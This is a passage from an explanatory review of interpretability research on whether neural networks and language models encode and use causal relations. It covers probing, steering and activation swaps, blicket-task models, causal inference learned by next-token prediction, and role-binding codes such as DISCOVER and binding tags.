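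On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored at least 0.990 from the first stage, step 1,000. The models' own answers improved much later. The largest model's answers went from 0.524 to 0.909 on the same scale by the end of training.

Adding the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage. Four of the other five effects went the wrong way, all within the first 2,000 steps. The one helpful effect appeared in the largest model at step 8,000 and had disappeared by step 16,000. With a threshold of two standard deviations, chance would produce about two detectable effects in 48 combinations. Meanwhile, the variable's strength along the probe's direction grew up to 57-fold. At the end of training, in the three largest models, the effect of adding the direction was at most 0.11% of that strength.

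These directions never reliably became causal, although the paper's subtitle describes representations as becoming causal later. The result does not show that the models ignored the target variable, because the largest model eventually answered well and so must have used some information about the target, perhaps along another direction. In the three largest models, the biggest effect anywhere was no greater than the noise level, so smaller effects could have gone unnoticed. The probes' near-perfect performance after only 1,000 steps may also reflect the wording of the prompts, and Xun reports no shuffled-label control in the main text. A repeat with two OLMo-2 models supported the same conclusion, but the result rated only "weak" under rules that Xun had fixed beforehand.

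Xun uses steering rather than patching (putting a saved activation back in at a chosen position). *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) explains that patching tests whether that activation affects the prediction, while steering tests whether changing it can control the output. Steering can fail even when the network uses the information.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, analyse why. They measure a concept by the total probability of the words that express it, and show that a small push along a direction changes this probability by approximately

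capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how strongly the push changes the model's output scores in general. Alignment is a correlation, ranging from −1 to 1, that shows whether those changes favour the concept's words. Responsiveness equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the words' current total probability. It is 0.5 when *p* is 50%, but only about 0.1 when *p* is 1% or 99%. If the imagined network were already 99% sure that A causes B, adding to the sum would therefore have little effect on its answer, even though the answer depends entirely on the sum.

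They measured these factors for 50 concepts in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 16,000 passages of web text. To get a direction for each concept, they subtracted the average activation for neutral texts from the average for texts that expressed the concept. They then compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for each factor. Low capacity cut the effect of a push by 84%, and low responsiveness cut it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, making the concept less likely.

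The effect also varied by position within a text. One prompt contained the statements that box A was blue and box B was green, followed by a question about the colour of box A. The direction for "green" had an alignment of 0.14 at the last word of the prompt, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". Although the last position had the highest capacity, the estimated effect on the answer "green" was 3.2 times as large at the earlier word. A researcher who tested only the last position could easily have underestimated the direction's effect.

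The same directions can sometimes be used for both reading and steering. Shafran and Geva trained probes that could use only the 128 directions with the highest capacity for each concept. Compared with ordinary probes, these raised the median steering score by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while their accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Most of what the ordinary probes could detect was therefore also readable from directions that affect the output. This makes it seem more likely that Xun's pushes failed because of how the probes chose their directions than because the network doesn't use the information.

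However, counting words is a poor measure for causal relations. A push that makes "green" more likely scores well even if it only favours the word and doesn't change which box the model treats as green. "A causes B" and "B causes A" contain the same words, so testing a causal relation still requires a swap and a question whose answer depends on the direction.

### What a claim should show

A claim that a network represents and uses "A causes B" should come with evidence that:

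- a probe finds the relation when word order, phrasing and the choice of events can't give it away, and does clearly better than a probe with random labels;
- erasing the direction harms causal answers more than erasing random directions does;
- swapping it between sentences changes the answers as the content predicts, including when the question is reversed, and leaves answers about other things alone;
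- the match uses a simple map, beats random rotations and an untrained network, and still works with new events, phrasings and answer formats;
- the states for ordinary sentences already lie where the network gives the corresponding answers, so the swap isn't joining two unrelated directions;
- the effect appears at stated layers and positions, in contexts where the answer could have changed.

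## Do networks learn causal structure from prediction alone?

A researcher who generates a network's training data knows which causal relations produced it, so she can check what she decodes from the network against them. Most networks in such studies learn only to predict an outcome or the next item in a sequence. Whether they learn causal structure this way depends on what the data contain. A network could predict the figures from the invented town perfectly with the causal arrow between isoniazid and tuberculosis pointing either way, so the direction has to come from something else.

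### Children and blickets

Psychologists study early causal reasoning with a box that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain objects, called blickets, on it. Blickets can't be identified by their appearance. In one task, object A sets off the box alone, object B alone does not, and the two together set it off twice. In another, A alone sets off the box three times, while B alone sets it off twice and fails once. In both tasks, the box goes off two of the three times B is placed on it. Yet children tend to call B a blicket only in the second task, where nothing else could have set off the box either time.

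McClelland and Thompson (2007), in *Using domain-general principles to explain children’s causal reasoning abilities*, doubt that the mind has a specialised module for causal inference. Alison Gopnik and her colleagues had concluded that children use such a module, which may be inborn, to build a "causal map" of what affects what. McClelland and Thompson imagine two objects fixed to the ends of a pivoting bar. If you can see the bar, you only need to know that connected things move together to predict that moving one object will move the other. If a screen hides the bar, the same prediction supposedly requires the causal module. They find this distinction between the two cases hard to defend. They also point out that three-year-olds often do worse than four-year-olds on causal reasoning tasks, which suggests that children learn the skill.

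Their network has no parts specifically for causes. Each object is a pattern over nine input units, which feed two hidden units, and these feed one output unit that predicts whether the box will go off. A second copy of the same connections handles a second object. In the first phase, the network learns from three objects that always set off the box and three that never do by themselves. Certain input units correlate with whether an object works, as the look of a switch might in a child's experience. The training data include each object alone and all nine pairs with one object of each kind, along with the outcomes.

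In the second phase, the network gets new objects with ambiguous patterns, for which its output starts at about 0.35. Its learned connections now stay fixed, and only the hidden pattern for each new object can change. The network goes through the task's events repeatedly, adjusting these hidden patterns until they account for all the events together.

A simplified version shows why this works. Give each object a single number, its strength, which starts at 0.35. The prediction for a pair is the sum of the two strengths, up to a maximum of 1. After each event, the strengths of the objects on the box move slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They settle at these values:

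| Events | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A works, B fails, the pair works twice | 1 | 0 |
| A works three times, B works twice and fails once | 1 | 0.67 |
| the pair works twice, then A fails | 0 | 1 |
| the pair works twice, then A works | 1 | 0.42 |

The first two rows match the children's different judgements of B. In the third, B gets all the credit for the earlier events because A turned out not to work. In the last, the events don't show whether B is a blicket, but B ends below the 0.5 it would reach if A had never gone on the box alone. Children's judgements of B drop in the same way, and they drop further when blickets have been rare. The example behaves similarly, with B ending at 0.36 if both strengths start at 0.1. McClelland and Thompson report that their network accounts for three sets of experiments with children, including the effect of how common blickets are.

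For anyone who agrees with Gopnik, the network lacks a causal map. Its designers made the objects inputs and the music an output, so it couldn't represent the music causing someone to put a blicket on the box. It also can't distinguish an intervention from an observation. It doesn't need to in these tasks, because an experimenter put every object on the box, so the objects that go with the music are the ones that cause it. If she had added B only when she knew the box was about to play music anyway, the network would have learned to treat B as a blicket. McClelland and Thompson worry instead that replaying the events many times in the mind might take a child too long.

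### Learning causal models from text

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that networks trained to predict passively received data can learn only associations. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, reply that such data can describe interventions. They quote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, in which Alice tastes what is in a bottle and shrinks, then eats a cake and grows. A reader learns the effects of these actions without performing them.

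To see what a network could learn from such descriptions, they generated text from a large family of causal models. Each model has four variables, with this equation for variable *j*:

*V*ⱼ = *w*ⱼⱼ + Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ*V*ᵢ + *U*ⱼ, with *i* running over the variables before *j*

Here *U*ⱼ is random noise. The four constants and the six weights between variables can each be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 models. Each model has an arbitrary four-letter name, such as A R T Q.

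Some lines in the text report data. Each contains a model's name, the variables (none, one or two) that someone set to chosen values, and noisy values for the variables. The other lines each give the solution to a counterfactual problem about what values the variables would have had if someone had intervened.

Suppose we observe that *V*₁ was 1.0 and *V*₂ was 1.3, and want to know what *V*₂ would have been if someone had set *V*₁ to −2.0. We first infer the noise from the observed values, a step called abduction. In a model where *V*₂ is *V*₁ plus noise, the noise was 0.3, so *V*₂ would have been −1.7. In a model where *V*₂ is 1 plus noise, the noise was also 0.3, but *V*₂ would still have been 1.3.

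Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained a 12-layer transformer to predict the next token of this text. For 1,000 of the causal models, the training text included about 3,000 lines of data each but no solved problems. They then tested the network on counterfactual questions about all the models. Its answers for the expected value of a variable were off by an average of 0.016 for these 1,000 models and 0.017 for the rest. Both errors are well below the 0.1 steps in which the text gives numbers, and always giving the average answer would have been off by more than 2. The network can't have memorised solutions it never saw, so it must have combined what it learned about each of the 1,000 models from the data with a general method learned from the other models' solved problems.

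This is good evidence that next-token prediction can produce causal inference, but the text made the task much easier. It labeled every intervention as such and included solved counterfactual problems for more than 58,000 models. In every model, the equations also allow effects only from lower-numbered variables to higher-numbered ones. The network therefore had to learn whether one variable affects another, and with what sign, but not which of the two was the cause.

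### Reading the model and changing it

The network stores each causal model in its weights, and processing the model's name brings that information into the residual stream. Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained linear probes on the activations at the last letter of the name, using 57,049 causal models, and tested them on 1,000 others. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| What the probe reads | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 12 |
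|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant for *V*₁ | 49% | 95% | 100% | 96% |
| effect of *V*₁ on *V*₂ | 40% | 60% | 76% | 72% |
| effect of *V*₂ on *V*₃ | 37% | 58% | 77% | 67% |
| effect of *V*₁ on *V*₄ | 35% | 38% | 45% | 64% |
| constant for *V*₄ | 34% | 42% | 50% | 46% |

The low scores reflect the limits of the probes more than those of the network. The network couldn't answer questions about *V*₄ almost perfectly if it had the constant for *V*₄ right only half the time. It must encode the missing information in a form that a linear probe can't read, or at a later position in the text. Butkus (2025) mentions in a thread that the full version of the paper also uses non-linear probes.

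To test whether the network uses the information the probes decode, they edited its activations for A R T Q, a causal model in which *V*₁ has no effect on *V*₂. They used gradient descent to adjust the layer 3 activations until the probe decoded the weight from *V*₁ to *V*₂ as 1 instead of 0. The network's answers then matched those that the changed equations imply. The correct number after the edit varies with the question, so just making one word more likely wouldn't produce these answers.

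It is surprising that edits guided by the linear probe at layer 3 changed the answers so precisely, because that probe was right about this weight only 40% of the time on new models. The short version of the paper shows one such edit. In the full version, Butkus and Kriegeskorte again describe the effects of their edits on the output as predictable, and Butkus says this version contains more quantitative results.

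Their network stored its causal models in its weights. *Counterfactual Reasoning* studies a task in which the examples come in the prompt instead, so the network has to work out both the hidden rule and the noise before it can answer. Transformers could do this too, and how well they did it depended partly on the variety of their training data.

### Evidence for a common cause

Thagard and Litt's simulation found a cause by looking up a rule its designers had supplied. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (September 2026), Mohammadpour and Franke described networks that learned to infer a cause from its effects and to weigh the evidence for it.

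The training text consists of three-letter groups. Each group comes from one of three contexts, and each context has its own six letters. A context can be thought of as a disease with two symptoms. The patient has the disease or not, with equal probability, and each symptom matches the disease (both present or both absent) with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context. One letter shows whether the disease is present, and the other two show whether each symptom is present. The letters appear in random order. When the symptoms come first, predicting the third letter means inferring from them whether the patient has the disease.

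If a symptom agrees with the disease 90% of the time, seeing it makes the odds of disease 9 to 1. Seeing both symptoms raises the odds to 81 to 1, a probability of about 99%. If only one of the two is present, the evidence cancels out and the odds are even. In one of the contexts, Mohammadpour and Franke never trained the network to predict the disease after both symptoms. To get this case right, the network had to apply what it had learned in the other two contexts.

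The experiment used 45 networks, each with 4,051 parameters. On the case left out of training, their predicted probabilities were about ten times further from the correct values than on average, but still much closer than random guesses. The probability they assigned to the disease matched the true probability when there was one symptom, but was somewhat too low when there were two.

These networks are small enough that researchers can trace how they do it. The attention layer roughly averages the vectors for the letters seen so far, so two symptoms that point to the disease give the same average evidence as one. The direction that records this evidence has only three values, for, against and undecided. To tell two symptoms from one, the network uses another part of the vectors, which records the variables seen so far. In this part, the patterns for the disease and the two symptoms add up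 to zero, so averaging two of them gives a shorter vector than either. The final layer then rescales the whole vector to a standard length, so the evidence becomes larger when this other part is shorter.

Suppose the part of the vector that carries the evidence has length 1 in both cases, and the part perpendicular to it has length 2 with one symptom and 1 with two. The whole vector then has length √5 = 2.24 with one symptom and √2 = 1.41 with two, so rescaling it to length 1 leaves the evidence part at 0.45 and 0.71 respectively. In the untrained case the vector shrank only 67% as much as in the others, which explains the networks' low confidence.

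Mohammadpour and Franke also pushed the activations along the evidence direction after one symptom. The predicted probability of the disease rose as expected, and that of the other symptom rose with it by the amount Bayes' rule requires. For example, if the disease is 90% likely and each symptom agrees with it 90% of the time, the second symptom should be 82% likely (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A direction that only favoured the letter for "disease" would not have this effect on another letter.

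The networks therefore learn how the evidence bears on the rival hypotheses and also compare the hypotheses. Neither Thagard and Litt's simulation nor ECHO could do both. But the networks only choose between two answers they have already seen, and they can't learn from the text that the disease is the cause. The text would be identical if the first symptom caused the disease and the disease caused the second symptom, with the same probabilities. Mohammadpour and Franke acknowledge this limit. They show that the network has the right pattern of dependence among the three variables, but the direction of causation comes from the names "disease" and "symptom".

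### When correlation wins

A network may also have evidence about the direction of an effect and fail to follow it. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) built cases where a correlation has the opposite sign from the causal effect, as it does for isoniazid and tuberculosis. In these cases, a hidden variable *Z* raises *X* and lowers *Y*, while *X* raises *Y*. For example, if *X* = *Z* and *Y* = *X* − 2*Z*, then *Y* falls by 1 in observed data for every rise of 1 in *X*, but raising *X* by 1 yourself while *Z* stays fixed raises *Y* by 1.

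Xun trained transformers with about 25 million parameters on text from many such systems, which had between 5 and 12 variables. Each prompt gives a few records and then asks what *Y* would be if someone set *X* to a certain value. Some records are observations, and others show what happened when someone set *X*. Xun asked about five values of *X* in each of 50 worlds and checked whether the answers rose, fell or stayed flat. Three networks, each trained with a different mixture of records, gave these results:

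| Records in the prompt | Right direction | Flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| both kinds | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| interventions only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

When a hidden variable affects both *X* and the outcome, observations alone can't reveal the effect of *X*, and following the correlation is a sensible guess. The first row is therefore not a fair test of causal reasoning. The second row is a better test because its prompts included interventions that showed the true effect. The four reversals in the last row are about what noise in the records would produce, since even a perfect analysis of those records would get about 9% of the directions wrong.

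The network that saw both kinds of record could still use the interventions. When Xun removed the observations from its prompts, it gave the right direction in 7 of 9 worlds. Its accuracy fell gradually as Xun added observations back, from 31 of 37 worlds with one observation to 22 with two and 17 with four. The drop from one to two came mostly from more flat answers, and with four the network reversed the direction in 11 worlds. Replacing the observations with zeros restored most of the right answers, so the extra lines alone did not cause the drop.

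Xun also copied activations from a run with zeros into a run with the real observations. Copying them at the positions of the observations restored the right direction, and copying them elsewhere did little. Copying at the observations worked equally well in nearly every layer, starting with the first, but had no effect in the last layer because nothing after it carries information from the observations to the answer. Replacing all the activations at those positions is close to removing the observations from the prompt, so the result locates the problem only roughly. A search for a few components responsible for the problem failed.

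The 41 right answers in the last row are also weaker evidence than they look. In every training world, raising *X* raised *Y*, so a network could be right by always predicting that *Y* would rise. Xun found this tendency by testing the networks on worlds from CLadder, a benchmark of causal questions based on small textbook models. Where *X* lowered *Y*, the network trained on interventions alone got the direction wrong in 24 of 27 worlds.

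Xun then trained new networks on worlds with effects in both directions. With interventions alone, the network now learned to read the direction from the records in worlds like its training worlds, but on CLadder it was still biased towards "up". With both kinds of record, the network's answers barely varied, even in worlds like those it was trained on.

### Why the edit restored so little

In *Located but Not Releasable*, Xun (2026) next tried a simpler edit to correct the network that saw both kinds of record. Xun first repeated the copying in 48 worlds, chosen from 608 because the observations measurably changed the network's answers there. In the best layers, copying reproduced 89% of the change that zeroing the observations produces. Adding one vector would be much simpler than copying, which requires running the network again without the observations and replacing many complete activations.

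The vector was the average difference between the activations with zeroed observations and those with real ones. Xun first trained a detector to decide when to add it, but the detector never triggered in 2,400 runs on worlds where the network needed correcting. Xun then added the vector every time and measured the network's average estimate of the effect when the true effect was zero. The estimate was 0.382 before the edit, 0.311 with half the vector and 0.264 with all of it, compared with a target of 0.08 that Xun had set in advance. In the 27 worlds where *X* lowers *Y*, the network's estimate had the wrong sign in 25 before the edit and 21 after it.

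The averaging is a likely reason. Suppose the activations for two observations are 3 and −1, and both should become 0. The average change is −1, and adding it to both gives 2 and −2. Their average is now right, but they still differ by 4. A correlation depends on such differences, which is why moving every point on a scatter plot by the same amount doesn't change the slope. Later layers respond non-linearly, so the shift can still have some effect, but it doesn't erase the correlation as copying does. Xun concludes more generally that linear edits of this kind can't do this at these layers, though more flexible ones might.

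The target of 0.08 may also have been too low for this edit. The 50 test worlds seem to be the CLadder worlds from the earlier paper, where the same network scored 0.386 on the same measure, which Xun attributed to its tendency to answer "up". The network trained only on interventions, and so unaffected by observations, still scored 0.233 on those worlds. Completely removing the influence of the observations might therefore have left this network well above 0.08 too. If complete removal would have lowered the score to 0.233, the edit achieved about four-fifths of the possible reduction. Comparing the 89% with the fall from 0.382 to 0.264 exaggerates how badly the edit did, because the two results measure different things in different worlds.

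Xun describes the causal structure in this network as linearly decodable but unused. The evidence that it is linearly decodable is weak. In *Located but Not Releasable*, a small non-linear probe scored 0.962 at telling kinds of worlds apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but a linear probe scored only 0.70 to 0.74. That task is also easier than reading whether *X* raises *Y*. The stronger evidence that the network could have answered correctly is that it did so once the observations were removed.

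### Does attention contain a causal graph?

Raanan Rohekar and his colleagues look for causal structure in the network's attention, without training a probe. Attention computes a new vector at each position as a weighted sum of vectors from that position and earlier ones. In a simple kind of structural causal model, each variable is likewise a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) uses this resemblance to derive a causal graph over the tokens of a sequence. The method tests which tokens are independent once others are known, and uses the results to draw the arrows. The researchers tried it on a model that generates moves in a game. Where the model made illegal moves, the method also failed to find a causal structure.

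Such a graph shows how tokens depend on one another, which may differ from how things in the world do. In "He has lung cancer because he smoked", the effect comes before the cause, and tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, so an arrow between the two would have to run from "cancer" to "smoked". Mohammadpour and Franke criticise earlier work, including that of Rohekar's group, for not separating causes inside the network from causes in the process that generated the data. Mohammadpour and Franke's own networks show the difference. Their attention depends only on position, so it is the same whether a letter stands for the disease or a symptom, though the network treats the letters differently.

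The two graphs can coincide when each token is an event and the tokens are in temporal order. Math and Lienhart, in *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph*, use a trained model to find causes in sequences such as vehicle fault codes. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) argues that, under certain conditions, a transformer that predicts future values also identifies the causal structure behind them. *Models with a Cause* proves that existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model from temporally ordered tokens if the usual assumptions of causal discovery hold. In these cases, token order gives the direction of causation, since a fault can't cause an earlier one. Hidden common causes can still lead to errors. Ordinary text is also harder to use this way, because a sentence about lung cancer doesn't have to describe events in the order they happened.

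### From invented worlds to human text

Human text rarely labels interventions. "Patients who took isoniazid had less tuberculosis" could describe a trial, in which researchers decided who got the drug, or a hospital's records. The text given to Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network always showed which kind of data it described. A language model has to infer this, often from what it has learned about medicine. It also has to recognise that "smoking", "a pack a day" and "her old habit" can refer to the same cause, whereas the invented languages have one token for each variable or value.

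But human text often states causal relations outright. A language model can be trained on thousands of repetitions of "smoking causes cancer" without any data on smokers. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network was given no sentence saying that *V*₁ affects *V*₂ and had to infer this from numbers. Experiments like theirs therefore can't show whether a language model learns causal relations from evidence, from people's claims about them, or from both. Mohammadpour and Franke suggest training small networks on text that includes tokens describing how other tokens were produced, which would make such experiments more like language model training.

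One clear success in a controlled experiment is enough to refute the claim that learning by prediction rules out causal inference, but such experiments can't show how common that success is in large models. Butkus calls it an open question whether the findings extend to real language models and more complex causal structures. Even within one artificial task, details can change with network size. When Xun trained a network with 0.93 billion parameters on both kinds of record, it still reversed the direction in 14 of 44 worlds, but these were mostly not the worlds that the smaller network got wrong.

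## Do language models bind events to the roles of cause and effect?

We can use a vector for "cause" to extract the cause from a language model's activations only if training has produced a code like the ones Smolensky and Plate designed by hand. McCoy and colleagues looked for such codes in small networks and large language models, and found good evidence for roles such as "third letter in the list" and "subject of the sentence". This evidence does not show whether "cause" is also one of the roles.

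### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

Their method is called DISCOVER, for "dissecting compositionality in vector representations". One example is a small recurrent network that reverses lists of letters. Its first half, the encoder, turns the list Q M Z into one vector of 64 numbers, and its second half, the decoder, turns that vector into Z M Q. The vector must therefore record which letters are in the list and where each one is.

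The researcher first guesses what the fillers and roles are. Here the fillers are the letters, and the roles might be "first", "second" and "third". A computer then fits a vector for each filler and each role, along with a matrix *W* and a vector *b* that are the same for every list, so that

*W*(Σ role ⊗ filler) + *b*

comes as close as possible to the network's own vector. The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, and the sum runs over the letters in the list. For lists that played no part in the fitting, the researcher discards the encoder's vector and gives the decoder the result of the equation instead. The score is the share of lists for which the decoder still produces the whole correct answer.

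The score depends heavily on the guess about roles. When a letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, the equation scored at least 99.98% on all ten copies of the reversing network. Counting only from the right did nearly as well, but counting only from the left did badly. Giving all letters the same role, which makes the code an unordered sum, also did badly.

A good score isn't guaranteed, because the equation is much less flexible than the network. If the roles count from the left, for example, the codes must satisfy

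code(Q M Z) − code(Q S) + code(V S) = code(V M Z)

because Q in first place and S in second place cancel out. Nothing in the network's design forces its vectors to obey this.

McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four network designs and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from its two ends. Counting from both ends averaged 97.3% in the worst of the twelve combinations and more than 99% in the others. Defining each letter's role by its two neighbours gave lower scores, although it allowed 729 roles instead of 21, so having more adjustable vectors doesn't explain why counting from both ends succeeded. The networks mostly recorded structure when their task needed it. When McCoy and colleagues trained networks to put the letters in alphabetical order, a task where the original order doesn't matter, the unordered sum worked fairly well.

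### What a full stop contains

A language model has no single vector for a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues started with the vector at the full stop, the first position at which the model has processed the entire sentence. They studied seven models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. For each model, they trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from that vector, then gave the network the equation's vector instead.

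An equation with the roles of subject, verb and object gave perfect reconstruction for sentences such as "The photographer called the teacher". This would have been impossible without roles, because "The teacher called the photographer" has the same words. For more complicated sentences, roles based on word order worked better than roles based on grammar.

The equation's vectors were sometimes easier to decode than the model's own. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model whose weights are public, the separate network reconstructed 71% of the complicated sentences from the model's vectors and 96% from the equation's. McCoy and colleagues think the model has a noisy version of a tidy code, and that the equation removes the noise. But the equation starts from the words of the sentence, so it can also restore information that the model's vector has lost. They acknowledge that a good fit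 shows only that the equation captures what the model's vector holds, which may be less than what the equation holds.

### "All gamblers are painters"

These results don't show that the language models use the code, since a separate network read it. McCoy and colleagues therefore replaced GPT-OSS's own vectors in every layer, at every token where the prompts differed, and had the model answer using the replacements. They did this for arithmetic, logic, computer code and three grammar exercises, such as turning a sentence into the passive.

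The logic task used syllogisms. In one prompt, the premises were "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters", and the model had to choose the first valid conclusion from a list of four. The answer is "No gamblers are polite agents". If the second premise were "All painters are gamblers", this would no longer follow, because some gamblers might be polite agents who don't paint. The answer would instead be "Some gamblers are not polite agents", since the painters are gamblers but not polite agents (the task assumes that every group has members). The model therefore needs to record which group is the subject of "all" and which is the predicate.

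The best equation treated each token's vector as a record of that token and every earlier one. A word's role combined its own place, such as "predicate noun of the second premise", with the place of the token whose vector held the record. With its vectors replaced, the model's accuracy on every task was within 2.4 percentage points of normal. Equations in which each vector recorded only its own token did worse. For syllogisms, roles based on logical structure worked better than roles based on word order, even though there were fewer of them (1,772 against 1,956).

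GPT-OSS normally gets only 76% of these syllogisms right. The researchers counted correct answers rather than answers that matched the model's usual ones, so the equation might reproduce the model's score without reproducing its mistakes.

"All gamblers are painters" has the same direction as "if someone is a gambler, then that person is a painter", but McCoy and colleagues tested only syllogisms, not conditionals. A conditional can also have the effect in its "if" clause, as in "If there is isoniazid on the bedside table, the patient has tuberculosis". A network could therefore encode the two halves of a conditional perfectly without encoding which is the cause.

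### Moving a word to another role

The equation also specifies how to change one part of a vector. To turn "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into "The polite economists stopped the tourists", the researcher subtracts the code for "polite" as an adjective of the object and adds the code for "polite" as an adjective of the subject. If GPT-OSS uses this code, it should then carry out its task as if it had received the second sentence.

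| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| change 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 | 97.8% |
| swap two numbers in a sum | 97.8% |
| move a letter from one list to another in a program | 95.0% |
| move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| move a prepositional phrase | 89.2% |
| move a relative clause | 95.8% |

The average across 31 types of edit was 90.3%. This is much stronger evidence than a probe would give, because each edit has its own predicted answer.

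The researchers also tried editing only the vector at the word itself. This usually worked for replacing one word with another, but was much less effective for changing a word's role. Information about structure therefore seems to be spread over the later tokens. Someone who edited only the token "smoking" could easily and wrongly conclude that a model had no role for causes.

Moving a word to a new role usually moves it to a new place in the sentence too, so the edits might have changed only word order. To find out, McCoy and colleagues compared two changes:

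- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

Both move "popular" from fifth to eighth place, but they change the grammar in different ways. Each edit worked on its own sentence in almost every case and on the other sentence in almost none, so the roles are at least partly grammatical. The separation was weaker for some sentences with relative clauses, where the wrong edit worked 39% of the time in one direction and 61% in the other.

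### Combinations left out of the fitting

None of this shows that the network builds "C in third place" from one vector for C and another for third place. It might instead have an unrelated vector for every combination. McCoy and colleagues built such a network with random vectors and found that DISCOVER fits it well too.

To tell the two apart, they left some combinations out of the data used to fit the equation. That data might include C in other places and other letters in third place, but never C in third place. The network had been given this combination, so the test concerns how it codes combinations, not how it handles new ones. If every combination had an unrelated vector, the equation could at best place the familiar letters correctly and guess the rest, which would succeed one time in six with three unfamiliar combinations.

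When the examples contained combinations that the equation had not been fitted on, it failed completely on the network built with random vectors but did far better than guessing on almost all the trained networks. In a preliminary check with five such combinations per example, it scored 86% to 90% on three of the language models, compared with less than 1% for guessing. In the same kind of check on GPT-OSS, with two such combinations per example and guessing at 50%, it scored 94% on syllogisms and 100% on code and grammar, but 43% on arithmetic.

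The scores of 86% to 90% depended on a penalty that discouraged the equation from using more dimensions than it needed. Without the penalty, the score was zero, because the equation was flexible enough to fit each combination separately. The penalty can't create a pattern that the network's vectors lack, but because the result depends on it, failing this test is only weak evidence that the pattern is absent.

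One could test causal roles the same way, by fitting the code for "drought" only on sentences where it is an effect and then checking whether the equation holds where it is a cause. Even if it does, the network may struggle with combinations that were absent from its own training. McCoy and colleagues mention networks that were trained with "hedgehog" only as a subject and often made errors when it was an object. They suggest that networks may develop orderly codes only for combinations that appear in training.

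### Was "cause" among the roles?

The study's equations had no roles for cause and effect, and its tasks included no questions about causes. The complicated sentences joined events with "when", "after" and "before", but not with "because". Smoking is the cause in both "smoking causes cancer" and "cancer is caused by smoking", but it is the subject only in the first. A network with a perfect code for subjects and objects could lack a code for causes and still work out the cause from the grammar each time a question required it.

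DISCOVER also doesn't identify a unique code. Circular convolution adds up the entries of a tensor product in groups, and *W* can do the same, so the equation would fit Plate's holographic code as well as Smolensky's. McCoy and colleagues accept this and claim only that the networks bind fillers to roles by some kind of multiplication and add up the results. They make no claim about how the networks compute these codes.

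A code of this family should be easy to read with weighted sums. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) provides some evidence for this from a network that tracks a board. An ordinary linear probe would learn a separate direction for every combination of square and colour. The paper instead fits one vector for each square and one for each colour, multiplies them to get the directions, and can reconstruct the board even when these vectors are short. The separate directions therefore share a common structure. DISCOVER's results are less direct evidence for linear reading, because the networks that read its vectors were non-linear.

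If causal relations have such a code, there may be no single direction for "the first event is the cause". In the earlier matrix for "smoking causes cancer", smoking is in the top row and cancer is in the bottom row. Exchanging cause and effect subtracts 1.42 from the top-right number and adds 1.42 to the bottom-right number. For "cancer causes smoking", the same exchange requires the opposite change. Suppose a researcher subtracts the vector for "A is caused by B" from the vector for "A causes B" and averages the results over many pairs of events. If every event is equally often A and B, these changes cancel, and only the difference in wording remains in the average. This common method of finding a direction could therefore fail even if the network encodes every cause correctly.

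### Tags for what belongs together

A transformer may not need multiplication, because it can keep the parts of a statement at separate tokens. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that the model adds a tag to the vector for each part. In one of their prompts, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand. On their account, the vectors for Alice and France share one tag, and those for Bob and Thailand share another. To answer a question about Bob, the model selects the country with Bob's tag.

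This scheme works because each token keeps its own vector. If the model added all four vectors together, the scheme would fail, since exchanging the countries would not change the total.

Feng and Steinhardt tested the idea on a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. They estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many prompts, then used it to swap the tags of the two countries. The model now gave each person the other's city, so its accuracy fell from 99% to 0% for the first person and from 100% to 3% for the second. When they also swapped the people's tags, the tags matched again and accuracy returned to 97% and 99%. Random vectors had almost no effect. Feng and Steinhardt found such tags in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, although the models solved one question-answering task differently.

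Tags would help with "smoking causes cancer and rain causes floods", because they would stop the model from pairing smoking with floods. But smoking and cancer would have the same tag, so it wouldn't show which one is the cause. Feng and Steinhardt's task didn't require this information, because the people were always in one role and the places in the other, so the words were enough to identify the roles. In causal statements, however, an event such as unemployment can be either the cause or the effect.

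### Three ways to find the answer

Later work suggests that these tags largely record order. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a part of the activation space that encodes whether an item comes first, second or third in the prompt, and showed that changing the activations there changes which items the model pairs. According to *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the model forms the order information in the middle layers, at the items' tokens, then moves it to the last token and uses it there to find the answer.

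Order isn't enough for long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, compared three ways in which a model might find the answer, using swaps such as this one:

- Base: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
- Source: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

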